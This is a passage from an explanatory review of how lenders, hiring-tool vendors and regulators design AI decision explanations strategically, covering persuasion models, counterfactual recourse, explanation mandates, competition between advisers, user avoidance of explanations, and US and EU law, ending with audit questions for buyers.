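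This method satisfies the obedience condition only to within the margin, so an applicant can lose by following the advice. In the one-action example, a margin of 0.1 would let the bank recommend paying in two thirds of cases instead of 60 percent. An applicant who followed the advice would lose 0.07 on average, leaving her worse off than if the bank had said nothing.

The researchers tested the exact policy in a simulation based on 9,282 customers with home equity credit lines. They picked four features, such as the number of satisfactory payments, and invented an action that improves each one. A model trained on most of the customers served as the bank's rule. It correctly predicted repayment for 1,320 of the 1,857 customers they had set aside, and the simulation used only those 1,320. This leaves out everyone the rule would have wrongly refused, who may need recourse most.

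The simulated applicants' beliefs were centred on the true rule, with varying uncertainty around it. The bank earned 1 whenever an applicant took any of the four actions. Its best policy earned at least as much as silence or full disclosure in every configuration, as it must in theory, and its average advantage grew with the applicants' uncertainty. The experiment measured only the bank's payoff, so it doesn't show whether applicants gained or how many acted without benefit.

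### Asking for as much as the applicant will do

A lender may care more about repayment than about the action an applicant takes. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) model how such a lender can use counterfactual explanations as incentives. The lender shows each refused applicant one profile it would approve, and she changes to match it if approval is worth the effort. The explanation is always true, but the lender chooses which profile she sees.

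Suppose approval is worth 1 to an applicant who has a 40 percent chance of repaying, and the lender's profit from a loan is the chance of repayment minus 0.5. Cutting her debt by a tenth would lower her payoff by 0.2 and raise her chance of repaying to 60 percent. Cutting it by a third would lower her payoff by 0.9 and raise the chance to 80 percent. She would make either cut to get the loan. The lender earns 0.1 if she makes the smaller cut and 0.3 if she makes the larger, so it tells her only about the larger one, and she gains 0.1 instead of 0.8.

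Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this choice by arguing that a greater improvement probably benefits the applicant in the long run. That may be right if she underestimates the benefit of having less debt. If her cost of 0.9 already accounts for that benefit, the lender is taking most of the gain.

If the lender chooses its rule and its explanations together, it has a reason to refuse people it would otherwise approve. Approving an applicant with a 60 percent chance of repaying would earn it 0.1 straight away. If it refuses her and she can reach 80 percent at a cost of no more than 1, it earns 0.3. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the lender's best rule refuses such applicants.

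The lender also reveals only a limited number of profiles, because someone posing as many different applicants could otherwise reconstruct the whole rule. Finding the best list of profiles is NP-hard, but repeatedly adding the profile that raises profit most earns at least 63 percent of the best possible profit. When the lender also chooses the rule, a randomized version of this method guarantees about 37 percent.

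In simulations on loan and credit card records, both methods earned the lender more than giving no advice, advice that asked for the least change, or advice meant to reach as many people as possible. Choosing the decision rule along with the advice helped most in the credit card data, where applicants cannot erase past late payments and few could improve enough under the original rule. When the only limit was on the total number of profiles, the method left out everyone over 60 and favoured the larger age groups. Reserving some profiles for each age group spread the improvement more evenly.

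### Stating what the change would achieve

The bank in the secret-rule model can exploit the applicant because she has to guess what its advice implies. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (Vo, Chau and colleagues, 2025) studies explanations that recommend a change and state its result. For example, a car insurer could tell a customer what her premium would be if she installed a tracking device. She knows her current quote, so she can compare the saving with her own cost, which the insurer need not know. If she follows the advice only when the saving is worth the cost to her, she is never worse off than if she had done nothing.

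This protection applies in every case, whereas the obedience condition protects her only on average. In the one-action example, if the bank had to state truthfully whether she would be approved now and whether she would be approved after paying, it could get her to pay in only 30 percent of cases, and she would gain 0.3, as under full disclosure. The protection is weaker when there are several possible changes. In the debt example, the lender could truthfully promise approval for the larger cut without mentioning the smaller one.

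Vo and colleagues prove that a lender who wants to avoid harm only needs explanations that recommend an action and state its result. These can produce any behaviour that a harmless explanation can, as long as applicants with the same features respond alike to the same explanation. The lender may have to ask applicants about their circumstances to meet this condition.

Approximate explanations of a decision rule can harm people by exaggerating what a change would achieve. Vo and colleagues simulated 100 customers who took an approximation of a curved pricing rule at face value. LIME's straight-line approximation led 95 percent of them to make changes that cost more than they gained. A curved approximation misled 49 percent. Recommendations that stated the result of each change misled nobody, even though the researchers chose the changes at random. The percentages depend on the invented curve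 and costs, so they are weak evidence of how often real customers would be misled.

In a second simulation, based on German credit records, the lender chose its rule and its recommendations together to make its predictions as accurate as possible. Its predictions scored 0.90 on a standard accuracy measure, against 0.84 to 0.86 with ordinary counterfactual explanations. However, only 84 percent of the simulated applicants found the recommendation worth following, compared with all of them under the ordinary explanations. The other 16 percent were not harmed, but the advice was useless to them.

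### Applicants who learn from each other

Harris and colleagues assume that each applicant sees only her own recommendation. Suppose instead that two applicants with the same features compare their recommendations, which the bank draws separately. If the bank advises only one of them to pay, both know that paying is pointless, because the bank always recommends payment when it would decide the outcome. They therefore pay only if both were advised to, which lowers payment from 60 to 43 percent of cases and raises each applicant's gain from 0 to 0.17. With five such applicants, payment falls to 31 percent of cases and each gains 0.29, almost as much as under full disclosure.

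The bank can prevent this by giving the same advice to everyone with the same features. Applicants with different scores could still learn by comparing their advice. If paying adds 40 points, it cannot change the outcome for both an applicant with 600 and one with 660, so if the bank advises both to pay, at least one payment is wasted. Harris and colleagues leave the case where applicants can share advice to future work.

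Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez simulated leaked explanations. Some applicants also saw a second profile, drawn at random from the lender's list, and followed whichever suited them better. The lender kept a large advantage even when leaks were common. A leaked profile may let an applicant choose an easier change, but the lender is still willing to approve that change.

People can also infer a secret rule from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) compares a published rule with a secret one that applicants try to learn and then game. Both rules are designed to withstand gaming. The paper calls the extra prediction error under the secret rule the "price of opacity" and gives a condition under which it is positive, in which case the lender should publish the rule. This error can arise, for example, when a rule built to resist gaming sets a higher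 bar and relies on qualified applicants to adjust, because those who misjudge the bar may fall short of it.

A lender can do better by revealing part of its decision rule than by revealing all or none of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) assumes that applicants share a prior over possible rules and that the lender may tell them something true but incomplete. The lender tries to reveal enough for qualified applicants to pass, but not enough for unqualified ones to do so.

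In an invented example, a lender's minimum score is 670, but applicants think that 670, 690 and 710 are equally likely. Approval is worth 2 to an applicant, and each extra point costs 0.04 to obtain by tricks that don't affect repayment. A qualified applicant has 650 points and an unqualified one has 625. If the lender says nothing, neither finds it worthwhile to raise their score, so the lender wrongly refuses the qualified applicant. If the lender publishes the minimum, both reach 670, and it wrongly approves the unqualified one. If it says only that the minimum is "at most 690", the qualified applicant raises her score to 690 and the unqualified one gives up, so both decisions are right. However, the qualified applicant then spends 1.6 on extra points, when 0.8 would have been enough.

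### Advice that raises the score but not the person's creditworthiness

A change can get a loan approved without making the applicant more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) traces the problem to features that predict an outcome without causing it. Adding certain keywords to a CV, for instance, may improve a hiring model's rating of a candidate but doesn't make the candidate more able.

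Keeping its rule secret can help a lender discourage such tricks. Suppose the applicant in the one-action example could also move her balance to a new card for 0.5. If this raised her score as much as paying off debt, no advice could persuade her to pay, because the trick would always be the better choice. If the trick worked under only half of the rules under which paying works, the lender could still get her to pay in 60 percent of cases. Under full disclosure, she would pay in 15 percent of cases and use the trick in another 15 percent.

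Tricks may seem harmless to the applicant, who gets her loan either way, but they can hurt her when the lender updates its rule. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that uses a model to select software engineers for interview and advises rejected candidates either to earn a master's degree or to increase their activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Software can fake that activity, and if many candidates use it, the next version of the model will learn that activity no longer indicates skill and will reject the people who followed the GitHub advice.

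The researchers tested this in simulated populations and in a model fitted to college admissions data. They refitted each decision rule on a mixture of old data and data from people who had followed its advice. In the college setting, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80 percent when the advice had aimed only at acceptance. When the advice had aimed at improving their real qualifications, acceptance did not change in any setting. The researchers had deliberately made the features that don't affect qualification easier to change, so the fall may be smaller elsewhere.

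Advice that improves people can also undermine itself. In an example from the same paper, half of all applicants have a degree. All applicants with a degree are active on GitHub, and 55 percent of them are qualified. Among applicants without a degree, 45 percent are qualified, and only those are active. The company accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be qualified, so it rejects only applicants with neither a degree nor GitHub activity. It advises them to get a degree.

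The degree makes only 18 percent of these people qualified, but in the data they all look the same as the earlier graduates. In this example, once they make up about 7 percent of the data, the updated rule rejects everyone with a degree, including those who never needed advice. König and colleagues show that this cannot happen if no hidden factor links the variables and neither the rule nor the advice uses features that result from being qualified, such as GitHub activity. Dropping those features may make the rule much less accurate.

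Another approach is to look for a stable rule, meaning one that retraining leaves unchanged after people respond to it. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) model how changing one feature affects others and how much it improves the applicant's true creditworthiness. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable rule if people respond weakly enough.

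In simulations on partly synthetic loan data, full retraining converged when people responded weakly but not when they responded strongly. On records of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card clients, it always converged. The more strongly people responded, the worse a rule that ignored their responses did compared with the stable rule. The proof guarantees convergence only for responses far weaker than those in the simulations. The method also requires the lender to know which features affect which, and Avasarala and colleagues leave uncertainty about this for future work.

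The prospect of a revised rule also weakens the advice. Under the bank's 60 percent policy, the applicant is only just willing to pay. If she sees a 10 percent chance that the bank will tighten its rule and refuse her even after she pays, the bank can recommend paying in only 54 percent of cases. It could reassure her by promising to judge anyone who follows its advice by the rule in force when it gave the advice. This promise costs a lender little if the advice makes most people creditworthy, but in the degree example it would oblige the company to accept a group in which only 18 percent are qualified.

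## Setting rules for explanations that developers supply

In most of the models covered so far, the designer decides what the user sees. A regulator, corporate buyer or auditor can instead set the rules for explanations before a system goes into use. She still can't take in a whole AI model with hundreds of inputs, so she has to decide which part of it to inspect.

### A lender and a regulator with different aims

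Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, study a regulator who oversees a lender's credit-scoring model. The lender wants the most accurate score. The regulator wants something slightly different, such as a score that stays accurate in a recession or one that favours the majority group less. She sees the model only through an *explainer*, a simple regression of the lender's scores on a few variables. She picks the variables and sets the coefficients that the regression must have, and the lender may then build any model that meets this condition. Blattner and colleagues prove that the lender will follow her instructions on the variables she inspects and set the rest of the model to suit its own goal.

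Here is a small version of their lending example with invented numbers. Half of all applicants have defaulted before. In each half, 30 percent have a credit line secured on their home. The lender and the regulator agree that a past default should lower the predicted chance of repayment by 20 points. People with a credit line repay more often than others in normal times, so the lender adds 10 points for having one, but they repay less often in a recession, so the regulator would subtract 10.

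| What the regulator requires | Average squared distance from the score she wants |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 84 |
| A model with both variables, inspected through past default | 84 |
| A model with both variables, inspected through the credit line | 0 |
| A model that uses only past default | 21 |
| A model that uses only the credit line | 100 |

An explainer built to summarise the model as fully as possible, which Blattner and colleagues call the agnostic explainer, would show past default, because that variable accounts for most of the variation in the lender's scores. But the lender and the regulator already agree about past default, so the regulator gains nothing by inspecting it. Blattner and colleagues prove that when the two sides want different scores for the same people, the regulator does best with a targeted explainer, which shows the variables that best capture the disagreement.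 If she worries about a gap between two groups, these are the variables that best predict which group an applicant belongs to, even if they predict repayment poorly.

The table also shows when to require a simple model. A model with one variable gives the regulator full control but discards information. It does better than a complex model with the wrong explainer (21 against 84) but worse than one with the right explainer. In general, a simple model is better only if a few variables capture the regulator's preferred score better than they capture the disagreement. If the two sides want the same score but care about different people, as when a hospital's patients differ from those a software vendor trained on, a flexible model suits both and a simple one only does harm.

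### The results on credit data

Blattner and colleagues tested this on about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's model used 518 variables to predict who would default within two years, and the explainer used five. The first regulator wanted a smaller gap between the average scores of majority and minority applicants. The researchers assumed that a lender would approve anyone whose predicted chance of repayment was at least 85 percent.

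| Model | Gap in approval rates (points) | Gap in average scores (points) | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, no constraint | 4.5 | 10.1 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, agnostic explainer | 0.9 | 4.6 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted explainer | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.1031 |
| Five variables, chosen by the lender | 1.8 | 6.2 | 0.1103 |
| Five variables, chosen by the regulator | 1.0 | 3.5 | 0.1142 |

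The targeted explainer closed the gap in approvals, and the complex model still predicted better than either simple one. The regulator's own simple model had a slightly smaller gap in average scores, however. The targeted rule also raised the complex model's error to 0.1031, the same as that of a commercial credit score used on its own. The simple models in this comparison were very simple, and a linear regression on all 518 variables had an error of 0.0959, almost as low as the unconstrained model's.

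The second regulator cared only about accuracy in a recession. To simulate one, the researchers assumed that 50,000 recently rejected applicants would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise. The choice of explainer hardly mattered, because signs of past trouble with debt predicted both ordinary defaults and the recession cases. Blattner and colleagues write that the lender and the regulator both prefer the complex model with either explainer to any simple model, but their figures support this only in part. With the weights they assume for the lender, the lender's average error is 0.131 under the targeted explainer. That is lower than the 0.142 under the regulator's simple model but higher than the 0.123 under the simple model the lender would pick for itself.

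A buyer of the hiring tool could use the same idea. If she asks how often the strength of the explanation matches the soundness of the recommendation, the answer under the firm's best policy is 85 percent, since 600 sound recommendations get the convincing explanation and 250 unsound ones get the weak one. The manager gains nothing from the tool despite this high rate. The firm and the manager disagree only about unsound recommendations, so the buyer should ask what share of those come with a convincing explanation, which is 37.5 percent.

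This approach requires the regulator to know where the conflict lies. The lender in the model also does not want to deceive her. A lender that did would put whatever it wanted to hide in the part she doesn't inspect.

### When a mandate to explain backfires

*Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers* (Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues, 2022) models a regulator who sets the amount of explanation for a whole market. Two firms sell an AI-based product, such as loans. They decide whether to offer explanations, then choose product quality, then prices. Quality is costly and explanations are free. Customers differ in how much they value quality and in which kind of explanation suits their case, and every customer buys from one of the two firms. The kind of explanation matters less as explanations become more complete, and at 100 percent both firms' explanations suit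 everyone.

That last feature causes the harm. If the two firms explain in different ways, each can charge a little more to the customers its explanations suit better. A mandate for full explanation removes this advantage. The firms end up with equal quality and cut prices until neither can cover what it spent on quality. In the model, both then leave the market, which makes everyone worse off, including the customers.

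However, a mandate drives the firms out only when the required level is close to 100 percent. Suppose the cost of quality and the customers' dislike of an ill-fitting explanation are both 1 in the paper's units. Each firm's profit under a mandate is then (1 − *level*)/2 − 1/144, which stays positive up to a level of 98.6 percent. Customers gain as the level rises to that point because prices fall. Without a mandate the firms would choose 97.2 percent, so in this case a mandate of 98 percent would help customers.

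If both firms explain in the same way, problems begin at a much lower mandated level. With the same parameter values, Mohammadi and colleagues find no equilibrium once that level passes 44 percent. They count this as harm, but the result is weaker than a prediction of harm, because a model without an equilibrium makes no prediction.

These results depend on the assumption that the firms differ only in quality, price and explanations. Real lenders also differ in reputation, branches and speed, which would soften the price war. The model also assumes that no new firm replaces those that leave, and that explanations are free. The second of these favours the mandate, since any cost would make the firms lose money sooner. The most important assumption for AI explanations is that customers like them as they might like a better screen. Customers learn nothing from an explanation and can't be misled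 by one, so the model has no bearing on whether a mandate limits persuasion.

The title is also more negative than the findings. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that mandates generally raise total welfare if the regulator picks the right level. An optional standard does equally well when customers care little about explanations, because both firms adopt it, but only the higher-quality firm adopts it when customers care a lot. In a simplified version of the model where firms have little freedom over price and quality, an unregulated market can do better than a regulated one. They suggest that this fits lending, where interest rates are often similar across firms.

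### Several persuaders at once

Competition might also make designers more informative without a mandate. In *Competition in persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica point out that media ownership rules, free-speech law and adversarial trials all rest on the hope that competition has this effect. The published version (2017) shows that the effect is ambiguous in general and depends on what each sender can reveal.

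Suppose the hiring firm has a rival who earns a fee whenever the manager refuses and can reveal anything about a case. Under the firm's best policy, a convincing explanation leaves the manager exactly at her threshold of 0.8. The rival can prove that a few of the candidates with convincing explanations are sound, which lowers her belief about the rest to just below 0.8, so she refuses them. The firm then does better by revealing more itself, and the two sides reach an equilibrium only when the manager knows the truth in every case. She then accepts 60 percent of recommendations and gets the full payoff of 0.6. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that directly opposed senders typically reveal everything in every equilibrium, however many senders there are.

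The manager benefits because the second adviser's motive differs from the first's. If both earned a fee from acceptance, neither would want to add anything to the 37.5 percent policy, and the manager would still gain nothing.

Each sender must also be able to add information to whatever the others reveal, a condition that economists call *Blackwell-connected*. Suppose one company holds candidates' test scores under code numbers and another holds the list that links the codes to names. Disclosing both would earn the first company 3 and lose the second company 1. A single owner of both would publish them. If the companies are separate, the second withholds its list, so the manager learns less than she would from a monopoly. The condition probably fails for many AI tools, since a second system that comments on the first one's advice often has no access to the data behind that advice.

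A busy manager may consult only one tool. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), several senders commit to their policies and the receiver then picks one of them. If a vendor shows the convincing explanation for 37.5 percent of unsound recommendations, a competitor can show it for only 30 percent. That gives the manager 0.12 per recommendation instead of 0, so she switches, and the competitor wins acceptance in 72 percent of all cases instead of 75 percent of the half it would get by matching the first vendor. Each vendor has a reason to disclose more than the other until both disclose everything. The paper proves that the receiver gets the whole benefit of the information in every equilibrium if the senders are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), similar senders compete for one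 receiver's business, and each reveals more as the number of senders grows.

*Competition in Persuasion* (Wu and Ye, 2021) reports a laboratory test in which people behaved roughly as the theory suggests. Two competing senders, who revealed information publicly one after the other, disclosed more in total than a single sender did. But these participants could see what each sender had committed to. Vendors can compete on honesty only if buyers can compare their policies, so requiring firms to publish their policies in a comparable form may help more than regulating what each explanation contains.

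### People who would rather not know

All of these arguments assume that users want informative explanations. Chan (2026) found in *Preference for Explainable AI* that some do not. Participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. They could choose whether to see an AI's predictions of which borrowers were likely to default and, separately, whether to see the reasons for those predictions. Roughly 80 percent asked for the prediction and only about 45 percent for the explanation, according to *Explanations on Mute*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary of an earlier version of the study.

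The difference was larger when participants' pay depended on the loan. Some participants received a fixed bonus, and others received one only if the loan was repaid. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, another summary, reports that the second group was more likely to look at the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. The explanation could reveal that the AI had marked borrowers down for their race or gender, and people who learned this became more willing to override the recommendation that paid best. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the gap between the two groups almost vanished. So people avoided the explanation because it could make a profitable choice uncomfortable, not because it meant extra reading.

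A second experiment left out the moral conflict. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year employment gap had caused an AI to label a borrower "high risk." They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those years in full-time study. This made the explanation more useful, because participants would now know to distrust the label if the gap had caused it. But their offers fell by 25.6 percent, and rose by 23.7 percent only after the researchers walked them through the reasoning.

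The average guarantee for a sophisticated user assumes that information is no burden to her, but it was a moral burden for Chan's loan officers. Their bonuses were at most a dollar, and professionals who have to answer for their decisions may behave differently. Still, a right to request an explanation is likely to achieve least when the person who holds it profits from not asking. In such cases it would be better to show the explanation by default or send it to an auditor.

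*Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms* (2021) found that consumers did not much like counterfactual explanations of decisions affecting them, except after a bad outcome such as a refused loan.

### What the law requires

Most legal duties to explain apply after a decision has gone against someone. In the United States, as Mohammadi and colleagues note, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit-reporting agencies to list the key factors that lowered a person's score. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must also send an *adverse-action notice* with the specific main reasons, which must be factors the lender actually considered. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it describes two acceptable ways to select them. Both compare the applicant factor by factor, one with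 people who only just passed and the other with all applicants. Lenders may use another method if it gives substantially similar results.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them that have no real human involvement. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract, that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. The company could then choose among many true counterfactuals, as the lender did with its refused applicant.

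The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring and credit scoring. Developers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output, and must supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and where it fails. A person harmed by a decision may ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The right to an explanation had a separate start date of 2 August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, so people may not be able to rely on it until the postponed rules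 apply. The Act's more general transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, do not concern the reasons for a decision.

| Rule | Assumption of the models that it helps to enforce |
|---|---|
| US adverse-action notices | The designer can withhold facts but not invent them, and has limited freedom in choosing which to show |
| EU data protection law | The affected person knows something of the decision rule |
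| AI Act duties on developers | The user starts with the right prior |
| AI Act right to an explanation | None directly |

The third row matters because overstated accuracy can cause losses. When marketing led the hiring manager to believe that 65 percent of recommendations were sound, although the true figure was 60 percent, she lost 0.14 per recommendation. An honest accuracy figure would prevent that loss, but it would only bring her back to zero. None of these rules requires a developer to commit to a published policy for explaining its recommendations, or to disclose how often a convincing explanation accompanies a bad recommendation. A hiring firm could probably meet all of them and keep its 37.5 percent policy.

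### Questions to ask about a developer's explanation

A buyer or auditor can't wait until the law on this is settled. The order of the questions below matters because a reassuring answer to the first makes the others less urgent.

1. **What does the developer gain when a user accepts the recommendation?** If it earns the same fee whether or not the advice is good, assume that it pools good cases with bad ones as far as users will tolerate. A penalty for bad advice changes this only if it is larger than the fee. If it earns more from failures, for instance by charging for replacements, even a published count of convincing explanations is no protection.

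2. **Who chose the method of explanation, and when?** If the developer chose it after seeing the case, the explanation shows only the best argument that it could find. A method fixed in advance is better, though the developer may have picked it for its persuasive effect. If the buyer chose it, she should check that it covers the point on which her interests and the developer's differ, since a faithful general summary can miss that point completely.

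3. **Is the policy public, including the rule for choosing among several explanations?** If so, the buyer can work out what a convincing explanation is worth and compare suppliers. If not, she should read every vague statement as the worst case it allows, and rely on the system's overall accuracy instead of on how good its reasons sound.

4. **Do users find out whether the advice was right?** If they do so quickly and reliably, the fear of losing business can keep a patient developer honest. If they learn only about the advice they followed, they can check how much of it was sound but not what they missed. If outcomes arrive late or depend heavily on luck, fines for bad results will punish unlucky developers along with dishonest ones, as Blattner and colleagues point out, and checks before deployment have to do more of the work.

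5. **Can an outsider sample cases that the developer did not select?** If she can, a few hundred accepted recommendations with known outcomes are enough to reveal a moderate change in the policy. If the developer picks the sample, it is one more explanation chosen by an interested party. And if nobody outside can look at all, the user should accept only recommendations that she would have accepted without the explanation, or pay to check them herself.
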